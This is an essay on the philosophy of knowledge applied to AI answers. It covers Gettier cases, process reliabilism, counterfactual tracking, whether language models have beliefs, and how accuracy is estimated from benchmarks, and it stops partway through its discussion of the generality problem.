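# Do correct AI answers count as knowledge? Reliability, tracking and tests for memorised shortcuts

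## Why a correct answer can fall short of knowledge

Philosophers have recognised since at least Plato that a person can believe something true and still not know it. This is one of the oldest observations in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and a similar problem arises with artificial intelligence. A chatbot that answers a school problem correctly may have worked out the answer, reproduced it from its training text, or responded to some feature of the question unrelated to why the answer is right. Philosophers developed their theories of knowledge with people in mind, but several of these theories depend on how a belief came about, and we can ask the same about a machine's answer.

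### True belief, luck and justification

Knowledge here means knowing that something is the case, such as that Vienna is the capital of Austria, rather than knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. Most philosophers agree that someone can know a claim only if it is true and they believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) uses a simple case to show that true belief is not enough. William flips a coin and, for no particular reason, feels sure that it will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but it was a lucky guess, and hardly anyone would say that he knew.

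Bertrand Russell's 1948 example is harder to dismiss because the man in it does something sensible. He looks at a clock to find out the time. The clock has stopped, but he doesn't know that, and he happens to look when the hands are right. Russell concluded that the man has a true belief about the time but not knowledge of it. OpenStax's *Knowledge* adds that the clock has a reputation for reliability, which gives the man a good reason to believe that it is, say, half past four. His belief is then both true and reasonable, but he still doesn't know the time, because he would have read half past four off that clock at any hour.

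The added detail matters because a good reason is what William lacked. The obvious way to repair the definition of knowledge as true belief is to require justification too, which makes knowledge justified true belief. According to the Stanford entry, it was mostly critics of this definition who spelled it out, so the common textbook story that philosophers accepted it from Plato until the 1960s is a bit of a convenient fiction.

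The best known of those critics is the philosopher Edmund Gettier. His *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) starts from two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, because good evidence sometimes misleads. The second is that if someone is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, they are justified in believing the other too.

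Suppose Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. His belief is true, and it is justified because he deduced it from something he had strong evidence for. But he does not know it, because his evidence was about Jones's coins and it is his own coins that make the belief true.

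Smith reasoned through a falsehood (that Jones will get the job), so a rule that knowledge can't depend on false steps would exclude his belief. The Stanford entry gives a counterexample to this rule in which there seems to be no reasoning. James, sitting in a park, sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that nobody could tell from a real dog by looking, but a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. James believes that there is a dog in the field, and he is right, but he formed this belief just by looking, without inferring it from anything false.

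Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that such cases will keep turning up, and gave a method for constructing them. The method starts with a belief that meets every proposed condition for knowledge except truth, then changes the story so that the belief is true by accident. In her example, Mary sees her husband's brother in the living room and mistakes him for her husband. Her belief that her husband is in the room is reasonable but false. If her husband is also there, in a corner where she hasn't noticed him, her belief is true but still isn't knowledge. The method works against any added condition that a false belief could also meet.

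Few claims in epistemology are as widely accepted as the claim that luck of this kind rules out knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several philosophers who say so. But not all luck is harmful. Someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it was lucky to get the book, but can still know what they learned from it. Likewise, a good article on a disease may have ended up in a model's training text by pure chance, but that alone would be no reason to dismiss the model's answers about the disease. Luck is harmful when the method reaches the truth only by chance, as when a stopped clock happens to show the right time.

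### Reasons the knower has, or a connection to the truth

Philosophers disagree about what a lucky believer lacks. *Internalists* hold that justification depends only on things internal to the believer. In the most common version, these are things the person can find by reflection, such as the look of the clock face or the memory of what the company president promised. Another version counts all of a person's inner states, even those the person cannot inspect.

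*Externalists* hold that whether a belief counts as knowledge can depend on facts outside the believer, especially how the belief is connected to the truth. One such fact is whether the clock is running, which the man looking at it may not know.

Both views have merits. Two people who look at two clocks, one running and one stopped, may have exactly the same experience and draw the same conclusion, and it seems harsh to call one of them less reasonable than the other. Internalists can say that both are justified, but they need something else to explain why only one of them knows the time. Externalists can explain that difference directly. They can also account more easily for knowers who can't give reasons. The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested that a reliability condition accommodates knowledge in animals better than a justification condition does. A dog can presumably know that there is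 food in the bowl without being able to review its evidence.

Externalist views are the natural ones to try on machines, because an externalist can start with things an observer can check, such as how often a method gives right answers and whether the answer would have been different had the truth been different. To apply the usual internalist view to a language model, one would first have to settle whether the model has anything like reflection. Asking it for its reasons doesn't settle this, because those reasons are more output, and someone would have to investigate whether they describe what led to the answer. The broader version of internalism is a little easier to apply, because engineers can record a network's inner states, but someone would still have to say which of those states count as its evidence.

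None of this proves externalism, because an internalist can look at a system that is nearly always right, find no grasp of reasons in it, and conclude that it has no more knowledge than an accurate thermometer. But externalism offers conditions that people can test from outside the system. There are three main ones. Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism makes justification depend on whether the process behind a belief tends to produce true beliefs. Robert Nozick's condition requires a belief to track the truth. Safety requires that the belief could not easily have been false.

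### What would have happened otherwise

Words like "would" and "could easily" introduce *counterfactual conditionals*, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. An example is "If the man had looked at the stopped clock an hour later, he would have got the time wrong", which is true even though he didn't look then.

To judge a statement like this, we start from the way things actually are, change only as much as the "if" part requires, and ask whether the rest of the statement holds. In this case the man looks an hour later, but the clock is still broken and his eyesight is the same. Someone might have mended the clock in the meantime, but that is an extra change the "if" part doesn't require, so it doesn't count against the statement. An influential theory by the philosopher David Lewis, published in 1973, puts the idea in terms of possible worlds,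 which are complete ways that things might have been. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if the second part holds in the *nearest* worlds where the first part holds. The nearest worlds are the ones most similar to the actual world.

The question "what if this were false?" is about the nearest situations in which a belief is false, however remote they are, whereas "could he easily have been wrong?" is about every nearby situation. Suppose George, who has two hands, believes that he has hands. The nearest situations in which he has none are ones where he has had an accident, and in those he would notice. He also believes that no demon is feeding him false experiences. The nearest situation in which that belief is false has a demon in it and is very far from ordinary life, so it is too remote to matter when we ask whether he could easily have been wrong. How close a situation must be to count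 as nearby is vague, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a real difficulty for theories that rely on the idea of nearby situations.

We can often produce some of these alternatives for a computer program by changing a number in the question, running the program again and checking the new answer, whereas with people we mostly have to imagine them.

### Language models, classifiers and benchmarks

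A *language model* is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The program uses a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random. Developers then train the network on enormous amounts of text from books, websites and computer code. At each point in the text, a training program compares the network's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

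Later rounds of training turn the text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers use sample answers written by people and ratings of the model's own answers. They also train many recent models on large sets of mathematics and programming problems, where software can check each answer and reward the model for correct ones.

To produce an answer, the software picks a token using the probabilities the model computed, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats this. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Many current models write out their working at length before they answer, and some products also let the model search the web or run code.

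Much of this training rewards the right output, however the model produces it. If the training text contains many sums, for example, the model's predictions improve whether it learns to do something like addition or memorises those particular sums. The basic procedure doesn't guarantee either outcome, and a large network may well end up doing some of each.

A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or pneumonia or no pneumonia for a chest X-ray. Developers typically train it on examples that people have labelled. When there are only two categories, a classifier can easily be right by accident, because even random picks will be right about half the time.

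A *benchmark* is a standard set of test questions with an answer key and a rule for scoring. A model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right. This resembles an ordinary use of the word "know". As the philosopher John Hawthorne pointed out, if a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the teacher seems to want only the number who answer "Vienna". Some philosophers accept a weak sense of "know" in which true belief is enough, and others consider this use loose talk. Most of those who accept the weak sense agree that there is also a stronger one, which William does not meet with his coin. A benchmark score alone does not show that a model meets the stronger sense.

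### One answer, three routes

A school test might contain this problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many rolls are left? The options, in order, are 33, 63, 27 and 117. A language model picks the third, 27, which is correct.

The model may have worked out the answer by multiplying 6 by 12 to get 72 and subtracting 45. Or it may have recalled 27 from its training text, which could have included a homework website with the same problem and its solution. It may also have relied on an irrelevant cue. If the test's author usually put the right answer third, and the training text included many of the author's other questions, the model could have learned to favour third options. It could then have chosen 27 without using the information about the trays and rolls.

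The irrelevant cue looks most like the stopped clock, because the model would have picked the third option whatever the numbers were. Recall is harder to judge. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford imagined Albert, who answers in a history quiz that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 but thinks he is guessing. Albert also gets most of the other questions right, because he once learned these facts and has retained them, and Radford held that he does know the date. Some philosophers disagree, but the case makes it difficult to dismiss an answer just because it came from memory, which is how people know most dates and capitals. But a pupil who remembers "27" and can't subtract has at most learned the answer to this one question, and the teacher presumably set it to test subtraction.

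Even a model that works out a correct answer may still not know it. Suppose it calculates 6 × 12 − 45, but gets 74 for the product and miscopies 45 as 47. The two errors cancel, and it gets the right answer, 27. As in the case of Smith and the ten coins, the conclusion is true but drawn from false steps.

In every case, the answer sheet shows option three marked correct. Which of these answers, if any, counts as knowledge, and how could anyone tell from outside?

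## Deciding who is supposed to know: the model, the whole system or the user

Suppose the model did the bakery problem properly, and a pupil then copied 27 from the screen into her homework. Most people would happily say that "the AI" knew the answer, which could mean either the trained model or the whole product built around it. The pupil now has a belief about the rolls too. One of these three may know the answer while another doesn't, so an assessor has to choose which one to assess before testing.

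### Three candidates for the knower

The trained model is the network with its weights. It outputs only probabilities, which other software uses to choose each token. Goldstein and Levinstein make roughly the same distinction in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They treat questions about representing the world as mainly about the language model, and questions about dispositions to act as mainly about the chatbot that developers build on top of it.

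The whole system includes the software that picks the tokens and any calculator, search engine or checking program that the product uses. Suppose a model writes ten short programs for the same job and nine of them fail. If the product tests all ten and shows the user only one that passes, that program will nearly always work. Someone who cares about reliability could say that the system knows the program works but the model doesn't, because only one in ten of the model's own attempts succeeds.

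Tools can also make answers worse. A model that would have named Canberra as the capital of Australia from memory might instead search the web, find a joke page and answer "Sydney".

The claim that a collection of parts knows something resembles an idea philosophers have considered about people. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with a failing memory who writes everything down in a notebook and always consults it has beliefs partly stored in the notebook. If they are right, there is little reason to insist that an AI system's knowledge must be inside the network. People who reject their argument can still measure how well the whole system does and reserve the word "know" for the user.

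The third candidate is the user. A thermometer presumably knows nothing, but someone who reads it can know the temperature, so a user could have knowledge even if the machine has none. A user can also lack knowledge even when the system's method is excellent. Someone who believes whatever appears on any screen might happen to open a good product instead of a bad one. His belief would be true, but he would be lucky in much the way that the man with the stopped clock was.

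### Paul's case for instrumental knowledge

The philosopher L.A. Paul argued for crediting language models themselves with "instrumental knowledge" in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. She keeps the traditional conditions of truth, belief and justification, but defines belief as a state that guides action and justification as reliable success, so that a machine might satisfy both.

In the bakery case, the answer 27 is true. Some state of the network led to the output "27", and producing output is the nearest thing a language model has to acting. If the model reliably succeeds on problems like this one, it also meets the justification condition. The argument is externalist because it doesn't require the model to have experiences or be able to defend its answer.

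The belief condition may be too easy to meet. A thermostat contains a part that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating, so it too has a state that, loosely speaking, guides action. A defender of Paul could reply that the thermostat's state does only one thing, whereas a model that has worked out 27 can then use it to calculate, for example, how many boxes the baker needs. This is only a difference of degree, but perhaps belief also comes in degrees.

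If the model favours the third option whatever the question, some state guides its output, but that state isn't about rolls. At best, it amounts to a belief that the third option is right. So the state must carry the content of the answer as well as guide action, and one correct answer can't show that it carries that content.

Paul has doubts about reliability, and they matter a great deal to her argument. If justification is just reliable success, then when a model succeeds only inconsistently, nothing else could justify its beliefs. It would have some true beliefs, in her sense of belief, but no knowledge. How reliable a model is also depends on which questions we count.

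Paul had already used the idea of instrumental knowledge in a 2024 paper with the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim, and Goddu, Noë and Thompson attacked it in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024). They object, among other things, that psychologists use the term differently, for what people and animals learn when they notice how their own actions affect what happens. In their example, lights on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow and red. Someone could learn to predict the next colour without understanding that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the pattern. They conclude that no amount of prediction adds up to an understanding of causes.

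This is a good objection to the claim that models understand how the world works, but it is weaker against the claim that they know particular facts. The person watching the lights may well know that green comes next. Knowing that 27 rolls are left, or that Vienna is the capital of Austria, doesn't seem to require understanding causes either. The word "prediction" can also mislead. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a "redescription fallacy", the mistake of inferring that because developers first trained a model to predict tokens, that is all it does. This inference ignores the later training and confuses the training goal with a full description of what the trained system can do.

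The other, more basic complaint comes from Goddu and colleagues, who say that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not good at arithmetic, because they are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. On this view, the pupil can know that 27 rolls are left, but the model can't.

An abacus is perhaps too convenient an example, because a person moves every bead, whereas a language model can produce a result that neither its developers nor its user had thought of. This difference doesn't refute the view, because a calculator can do the same and few people think that calculators know things. A better reply is that being useful to someone else doesn't rule out knowledge. An accountant, for example, works for her clients' purposes and knows a lot about tax. The abacus presumably lacks knowledge because it has no beliefs, and the dispute is about whether a language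 model has any.

### Can a model believe anything?

Opinion is divided on whether models know things at all. In a survey of 105 people published in 2024, 54% of the philosophers said that models did not know things and 11% said that they did. Among the computer scientists, 31% said that they did not and 34% said that they did. About a third of each group gave neither answer. The groups were small, and the respondents were judging the models of the time. Some of the gap between the groups may arise because computer scientists often say that a program "knows" something when they mean only that it has stored it.

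Many people who deny that models know things would argue that models are not conscious. *Can AI Know?* (2024) replies with a dilemma. The traditional analysis defines knowledge as true, justified belief that isn't a Gettier case. It doesn't mention phenomenal experience, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the knower. We must therefore either accept that a system without experience could have knowledge or change the analysis.

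The dilemma doesn't show that any existing system knows anything, because knowledge also requires belief. A critic can say that belief requires consciousness, and that knowledge therefore does too. This is harder to maintain than it looks, because people have most of their beliefs without attending to them. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Philosophers call this a *dispositional belief* and distinguish it from a *disposition to believe*, which is a readiness to form a belief once the question comes up. She is probably disposed to believe that Vienna is larger than her kitchen, but she may not believe it until someone asks.

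If models have anything like these states, a memorised answer resembles a dispositional belief, because it is already stored. An answer the model can work out but hasn't yet is more like a disposition to believe. So the pupil's chatbot might have no belief about the rolls until it has done the sum. But the critic can still say that a system that is never conscious differs from the sleeping woman, who was once awake.

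Experts also disagree about whether AI systems will stay unconscious. The book *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 60% expected it by 2100. It also lists prominent sceptics, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block. Arguing that machines lack knowledge because they lack consciousness means relying on a premise that may be harder to establish than the conclusion.

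Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater raised a different objection in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that a language model is built to produce text that looks right and doesn't aim at truth. If belief aims at truth, as a number of philosophers hold, the model's answers don't express beliefs.

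Goldstein and Levinstein agree that the first stage of training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but they point out that representing the world could help it predict text about the world. A model that has picked up some physics will better predict the next word in a physics textbook. Later training can add more direct pressure, as when a program rewards only correct solutions to mathematics problems. People can also come to know things without caring about the truth for its own sake. A student who learns dates only to win money on a quiz show still knows them.

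The objection is stronger against some answers than others. A model rewarded for thousands of correct sums is in a better position on arithmetic than on the biography of a minor poet, where a plausible invention might have pleased its raters. An assessor shouldn't expect one verdict to cover both the arithmetic and the biography.

Incoherent answers are, to my mind or anyone's who has used a chatbot for long, a more practical worry.

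Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether the platypus is a mammal, and "yes" when asked whether the platypus lays eggs, but "no" when asked whether any mammals lay eggs. The first two answers are correct, and together they imply that the third is false.

On a strict view, the model doesn't believe that the platypus is a mammal, because believing something partly means accepting what plainly follows from it. That standard would deny beliefs to children and to most adults as well. A child could easily give the same three answers, having learned about the platypus from one book and a rule about mammals from another. We would normally say that the child has two true beliefs and a false one, and hasn't put them together.

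The platypus answers alone don't rule out belief, but enough instability around the same claim would. If the model also answered that the platypus is a bird, or if its answers about mammals changed whenever the wording did, it would have no settled view to call a belief.

### Representation, action and tacit knowledge

Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory explains belief in terms of some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions for representation. For example, a model's internal states carry information about the world and help cause its output, and the structure of these states can mirror the structure of what they represent.

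One of their examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe got only 1.7% of squares wrong. This is good evidence that the activity contained information about the board, although it doesn't by itself show that the model used that information.

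A sceptic may say that text alone can't connect a model to real rolls or real cats. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that there is a causal chain, though a long one, because cats cause people to write about cats and that writing shapes the model. Many newer models also take in images, so whether the objection applies depends on the model.

They are much less confident about action. They ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by its pursuing goals. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but consider the evidence inconclusive. This matters for Paul's argument because she defines belief as a state that guides action. Her condition is easy to meet if printing an answer counts as an action, but if action requires goals, it is unclear whether chatbots meet it.

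In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding (2025) suggests a more modest notion, the philosopher Martin Davies's *tacit knowledge*, which falls between knowing a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge, because programmers wrote the rules into a database and the program looks them up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside it. A classifier that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". To have tacit knowledge of one of these rules, it needs an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and helps cause its answers.

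Budding argues, against Davies's own view of neural networks, that language models can meet this standard, and offers preliminary evidence that some do. In one experiment, researchers altered a model's stored association to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. The change carried over to related questions, and the model described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The researchers seem to have changed something the model used in many answers, not just one memorised sentence.

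But the Eiffel Tower is not in Berlin, so nobody can know that it is. If the edited model has the same kind of internal structure as before, then tacit knowledge in this sense doesn't require truth. It is closer to what other philosophers would call belief, and it helps with the belief condition for knowledge but not with truth or justification.

### The user: reading an instrument or taking someone's word

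The pupil who copied down 27 might have treated the chatbot like a calculator or like a clever classmate. If it is an instrument, her knowledge depends on whether it works and perhaps on whether she has reason to think so. She doesn't need to settle whether it believes anything. But a good calculator is about as dependable on one sum as on another, whereas a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject and may be excellent on one and poor on the next, with answers that sound equally confident.

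If the chatbot is more like a classmate, the pupil is relying on *testimony*, which is how people learn most of what they know from others. She might then ask whether her source is competent and honest, and press it for an explanation. But philosophers usually define testimony as requiring the speaker to intend the words as testimony, and Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks that current AI systems probably have no such intentions. Daniel Bracker, René van Woudenberg and Christopher Ranalli similarly hold, in an abstract in PT-AI's *Posters I Abstracts*, that ChatGPT can't assert or promise anything, and can provide testimony only with many qualifications.

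Bell proposes keeping the definition of testimony unchanged and treating AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers where this helps. Physicists have similarly treated gas molecules as if they were billiard balls. Choosing between two chatbots resembles choosing between two experts, and some of the same questions apply, such as how each has done in the past. Other questions are less useful for chatbots. A nervous manner may give away a human liar, but there is no reason to expect a chatbot's false answers to sound different from its true ones.

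The instrument view is the safer starting point for assessing an answer, because it relies on a measured record and assumes nothing about the machine's mind. The testimony view can still suggest what to check, and even it may not require the source to believe what it says. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagined a teacher who rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately because it is her job. Her pupils can apparently come to know things about evolution that she doesn't believe. If that is right, a chatbot without beliefs could also be a source of knowledge.

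### Assessing an answer while the belief question is open

An assessor who can't settle whether models have beliefs can treat the model's answer as if it were a belief and test the other conditions for knowledge. The assessor can check whether the answer is true, whether the process behind it usually gives true answers, and whether the system would have given a different answer if the baker had sold 50 rolls instead of 45. If the answer fails a condition that knowledge requires, the model doesn't know, whether or not it has beliefs. If the answer passes every test, the assessor can say that the model knows, provided that it believes the answer. The same results help to show whether a user could gain knowledge by relying on the model.

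The paper that reported the 2024 survey sets out five definitions of knowledge for language models. None includes tracking, even though the paper cites Nozick as a source for justified true belief. One definition requires only true belief, so a model could satisfy it by favouring third options, provided that the assessor counted its output as a belief.

A single output is also a poor stand-in for a belief, because the software picks tokens partly by chance. If the system answers 27 in 19 runs out of 20, we can reasonably treat 27 as its answer. If it answers 27 in 8 runs and 33 in 7, it has no settled answer to assess, even if the pupil happened to see a correct run. The assessor should also record which model, tools and settings produced the answer, since a result for the model with a calculator may not hold without one.

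## Stating the process that produced the answer and measuring its reliability

The system answers 27 to the bakery problem in 19 runs out of 20, and 27 is correct, but this does not settle whether the system reached the answer in a good way. According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, set out in his 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?*, that depends on how often the same way of answering leads to the truth. To apply the theory, an assessor has to identify the process that produced the answer, which is by far the harder job, and measure how often that process succeeds.

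### Goldman's theory

Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation give people unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually give them justified ones. Goldman noticed that the first group of processes often leads to error and the second mostly leads to truth. According to *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998), the central idea is that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs.

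Goldman's full version treats reasoning separately, because reasoning starts from other beliefs. Even correct subtraction can give a wrong answer if someone starts with the wrong numbers. So he requires reasoning to be only *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it mostly gives true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs. The starting beliefs must be justified too. He also excludes cases where the person had another reliable process available that would have led them to drop the belief.

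The model that got 74 for 6 × 12 and miscopied 45 as 47 reached 27 by luck. If it usually multiplies and copies badly, 74 and 47 were unjustified, and so was its conclusion. If it usually does both well, 74 and 47 could be justified false beliefs. Its conclusion would then be like Smith's belief about the ten coins, which was justified and true but not knowledge. Reliability alone therefore doesn't exclude Gettier cases. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) describes reliabilist knowledge as true belief from a reliable process plus some further condition to exclude such cases.

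Goldman defined reliability as a *tendency* to produce true beliefs, which could mean either an observed frequency or a *propensity*. The observed frequency is the share of the process's answers so far that were true. The propensity is the share that would be true over a suitable range of cases, including cases that never come up. A chatbot withdrawn after a single correct answer has a frequency of 100%, but its propensity may have been 60%. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, prefers propensity and calls Goldman a frequentist, although Goldman's 1979 paper left the choice open.

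Propensity is the more useful notion for deciding whether to trust the next answer. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's comparison with coffee, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes a good espresso tomorrow more likely, as long as the machine is still there. A lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. Whether the same machine is still there matters for AI products, because a company can replace the model and keep the product's name.

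### Estimating reliability from a test

Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so assessors estimate it from a sample. Suppose an assessor draws 200 arithmetic problems at random from a large collection, and the system gets 190 right. Its score is 95%, but a system with a true accuracy of 93% could easily have scored that too. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. One standard method, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, keeps every accuracy p for which

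|0.95 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 200).

The square root is the typical distance between a system's true accuracy and its score on 200 questions. Scores fall within 1.96 times that distance about 95% of the time, so solving for p gives what statisticians call a 95% interval, here from about 91% to 97%. With 1,900 right out of 2,000, the range would shrink to about 94% to 96%.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. A system that errs on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of answering 300 in a row correctly, so a run of 300 correct answers is still just about compatible with a 1% error rate. At that rate, a product that answers a million questions a day would get 10,000 of them wrong.

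These calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions the system will face. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, stress that developers also mustn't have used the test questions to choose the system. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 90% and each making errors independently. If the developer runs them all on the same 200 questions and keeps the best, that version will typically score about 94%. Its extra four points came from luck, so its score on fresh questions will probably fall back to 90%.

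The 200 questions also need to be reasonably independent. If someone wrote 20 problems and made ten copies of each, changing only the baker's name, the test would contain much less information than the formula assumes. General chatbots pose a deeper difficulty, which Grote and colleagues also raise. Users can ask them almost anything, so it is unclear what collection of questions the sample should come from.

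### High accuracy without looking

Even a precisely measured accuracy can mislead when one answer is nearly always right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people screened have pneumonia. A program that prints "healthy" for every X-ray is right about the other 980, so it is 98% accurate, but it finds none of the people who are ill.

If 20 of 1,000 people X-rayed are ill, a program that clears everyone is 98% accurate but useless. A program that finds 18 of the 20 ill people and clears 931 of the 980 healthy ones is useful, yet its overall accuracy is lower, at 94.9%. Statisticians therefore report the results for ill and healthy people separately. The useful program correctly classifies 90% of the ill people and 95% of the healthy ones, compared with 0% and 100% for the useless program.

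Separating the results by answer also helps. The useful program gives the answer "ill" 67 times and is right only 18 times, or 27%. It gives the answer "healthy" 933 times and is wrong only twice. For a patient, "healthy" is therefore a very reliable answer, while "ill" is mainly a reason for another test.

This is awkward for reliabilism as well as for statistics. A healthy patient who believes the program that always prints "healthy" has a true belief from a process that is right 98% of the time. If 98% is reliable enough, her belief is justified, yet the program's output doesn't depend on the state of her lungs, just as the stopped clock's reading didn't depend on the time. Raising the required accuracy doesn't help, because with a rarer disease the same program would be 99.99% accurate. A reliabilist can describe the process differently or add another condition, such as Nozick's requirement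 that the patient would not hold the belief if it were false and she used the same method.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computers because of a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys had raised about simulations. A large simulation runs through far more steps than any person could check. If scientists had to check every step to be justified in believing the result, they hardly ever would be. Durán and Formanek hold that a researcher's belief about a result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, a view they call *computational reliabilism*.

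Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Programmers can check that the code solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements. Researchers can compare differently built models to see whether they agree. They can also look at how well the methods have worked in the past and draw on expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own.

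Goldman thinks a person can be justified without having any idea whether the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want a researcher who calls a checking method reliable to have reasons for saying so. Their stricter requirement fits scientific practice, but those reasons may need checking in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this checking ends.

Durán later extended the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. He now groups the *reliability indicators* under technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the relevant community.

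Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and suggested that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might help patients with COVID-19. The search method had a good record on similar problems, and the system used a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Other researchers then warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and the team that proposed it largely accepted the warning. None of this evidence required anyone to trace how the program arrived at baricitinib, which is why Durán says justification doesn't depend on *transparency*, meaning showing how an algorithm's internal workings led to its output.

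Durán contrasts this with a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". He reports that it was right about 95% of the time, but his figure of 0.954 is actually the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. The performance was still high, and it fell to roughly chance when Wu and Zhang retrained the program with random labels. Durán nevertheless argues that no one could be justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, because the program had no connection with what researchers know about crime.

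Durán's definition doesn't obviously support his verdict on the program, though many people will share that verdict. If reliability just means producing true outputs most of the time, a program that did so would be reliable whether or not it used any criminology. Durán could say that the missing science is evidence that the program would fail on other photographs, which seems likely. But if he means that a program without the science is unreliable even when it keeps getting the answers right, he has added a condition that has little to do with reliability.

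*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, January 2026) points towards the evidential reading. It treats a person and an AI system working under fixed rules as a single process. The rules might require a doctor to make her own diagnosis before she sees the program's. The pair achieves *complementarity* if it makes fewer errors than either the person or the system alone. For example, a doctor who errs in 12% of cases and a program that errs in 10% achieve it if they err in only 7% together.

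Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity, where a human-AI pair does better than either partner alone, as evidence of reliability and not as part of its definition. A doctor who simply followed a program that never errs would be part of a reliable pair without complementarity, because there would be nothing to improve. Two very poor judges could achieve complementarity and still be wrong most of the time. Complementarity is also hard to achieve: Ferrario and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which human-AI pairs often beat people working alone but, on average, did not beat the better of the two partners. So an assessor can't assume that a doctor's oversight makes a program's answers more reliable.

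Grote and colleagues suspect that computational reliabilism may assume what it is meant to establish. Expert trust and established practice are good evidence in a field where people already know how to use such systems. But people in courts and hospitals are still arguing about how much weight the outputs deserve, so experts' acceptance can't yet settle that question.

Andrew Smart and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that in high-stakes uses, reliability doesn't supply the moral justification that people also need before acting on an output. Even if Wu and Zhang's program were right 99% of the time, it would be unjust for a court to jail people because of their faces. This objection doesn't refute reliabilism as a theory of knowledge, but it does mean that showing a system knows something wouldn't settle whether anyone may act on it.

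### One answer, many processes

All of this assumes that we know which process we are measuring. A particular run of a model gives only one answer, so only a *type* of process, which can occur many times, can have a success rate. But every run belongs to many types. The table shows four descriptions of the run that gave the pupil the answer 27, with invented but realistic figures.

| Description of the process | Share of answers that are true |
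|---|---|
| Answering any question a user asks | 80% |
| Answering a school arithmetic problem | 96% |
| Answering a two-step problem with numbers below 100, with written working | 99% |
| Choosing the third option in a multiple-choice test | 70% |

All four descriptions are accurate, but if justification requires 90% reliability, the answer is justified under two of them and unjustified under the other two. This is the *generality problem*. Conee and Feldman illustrate it with a woman who sees a maple tree through her window. Her process can be described as using her eyes, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, or classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case the windowpane. People are quite good at the first two and generally bad at the third.

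Very broad types of process group good and bad beliefs together. For example, a quick glance is enough to tell someone that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. A type so narrow that it covers only this one run is 100% reliable if the answer is true and 0% reliable if it is false, so every true belief counts as reliable.

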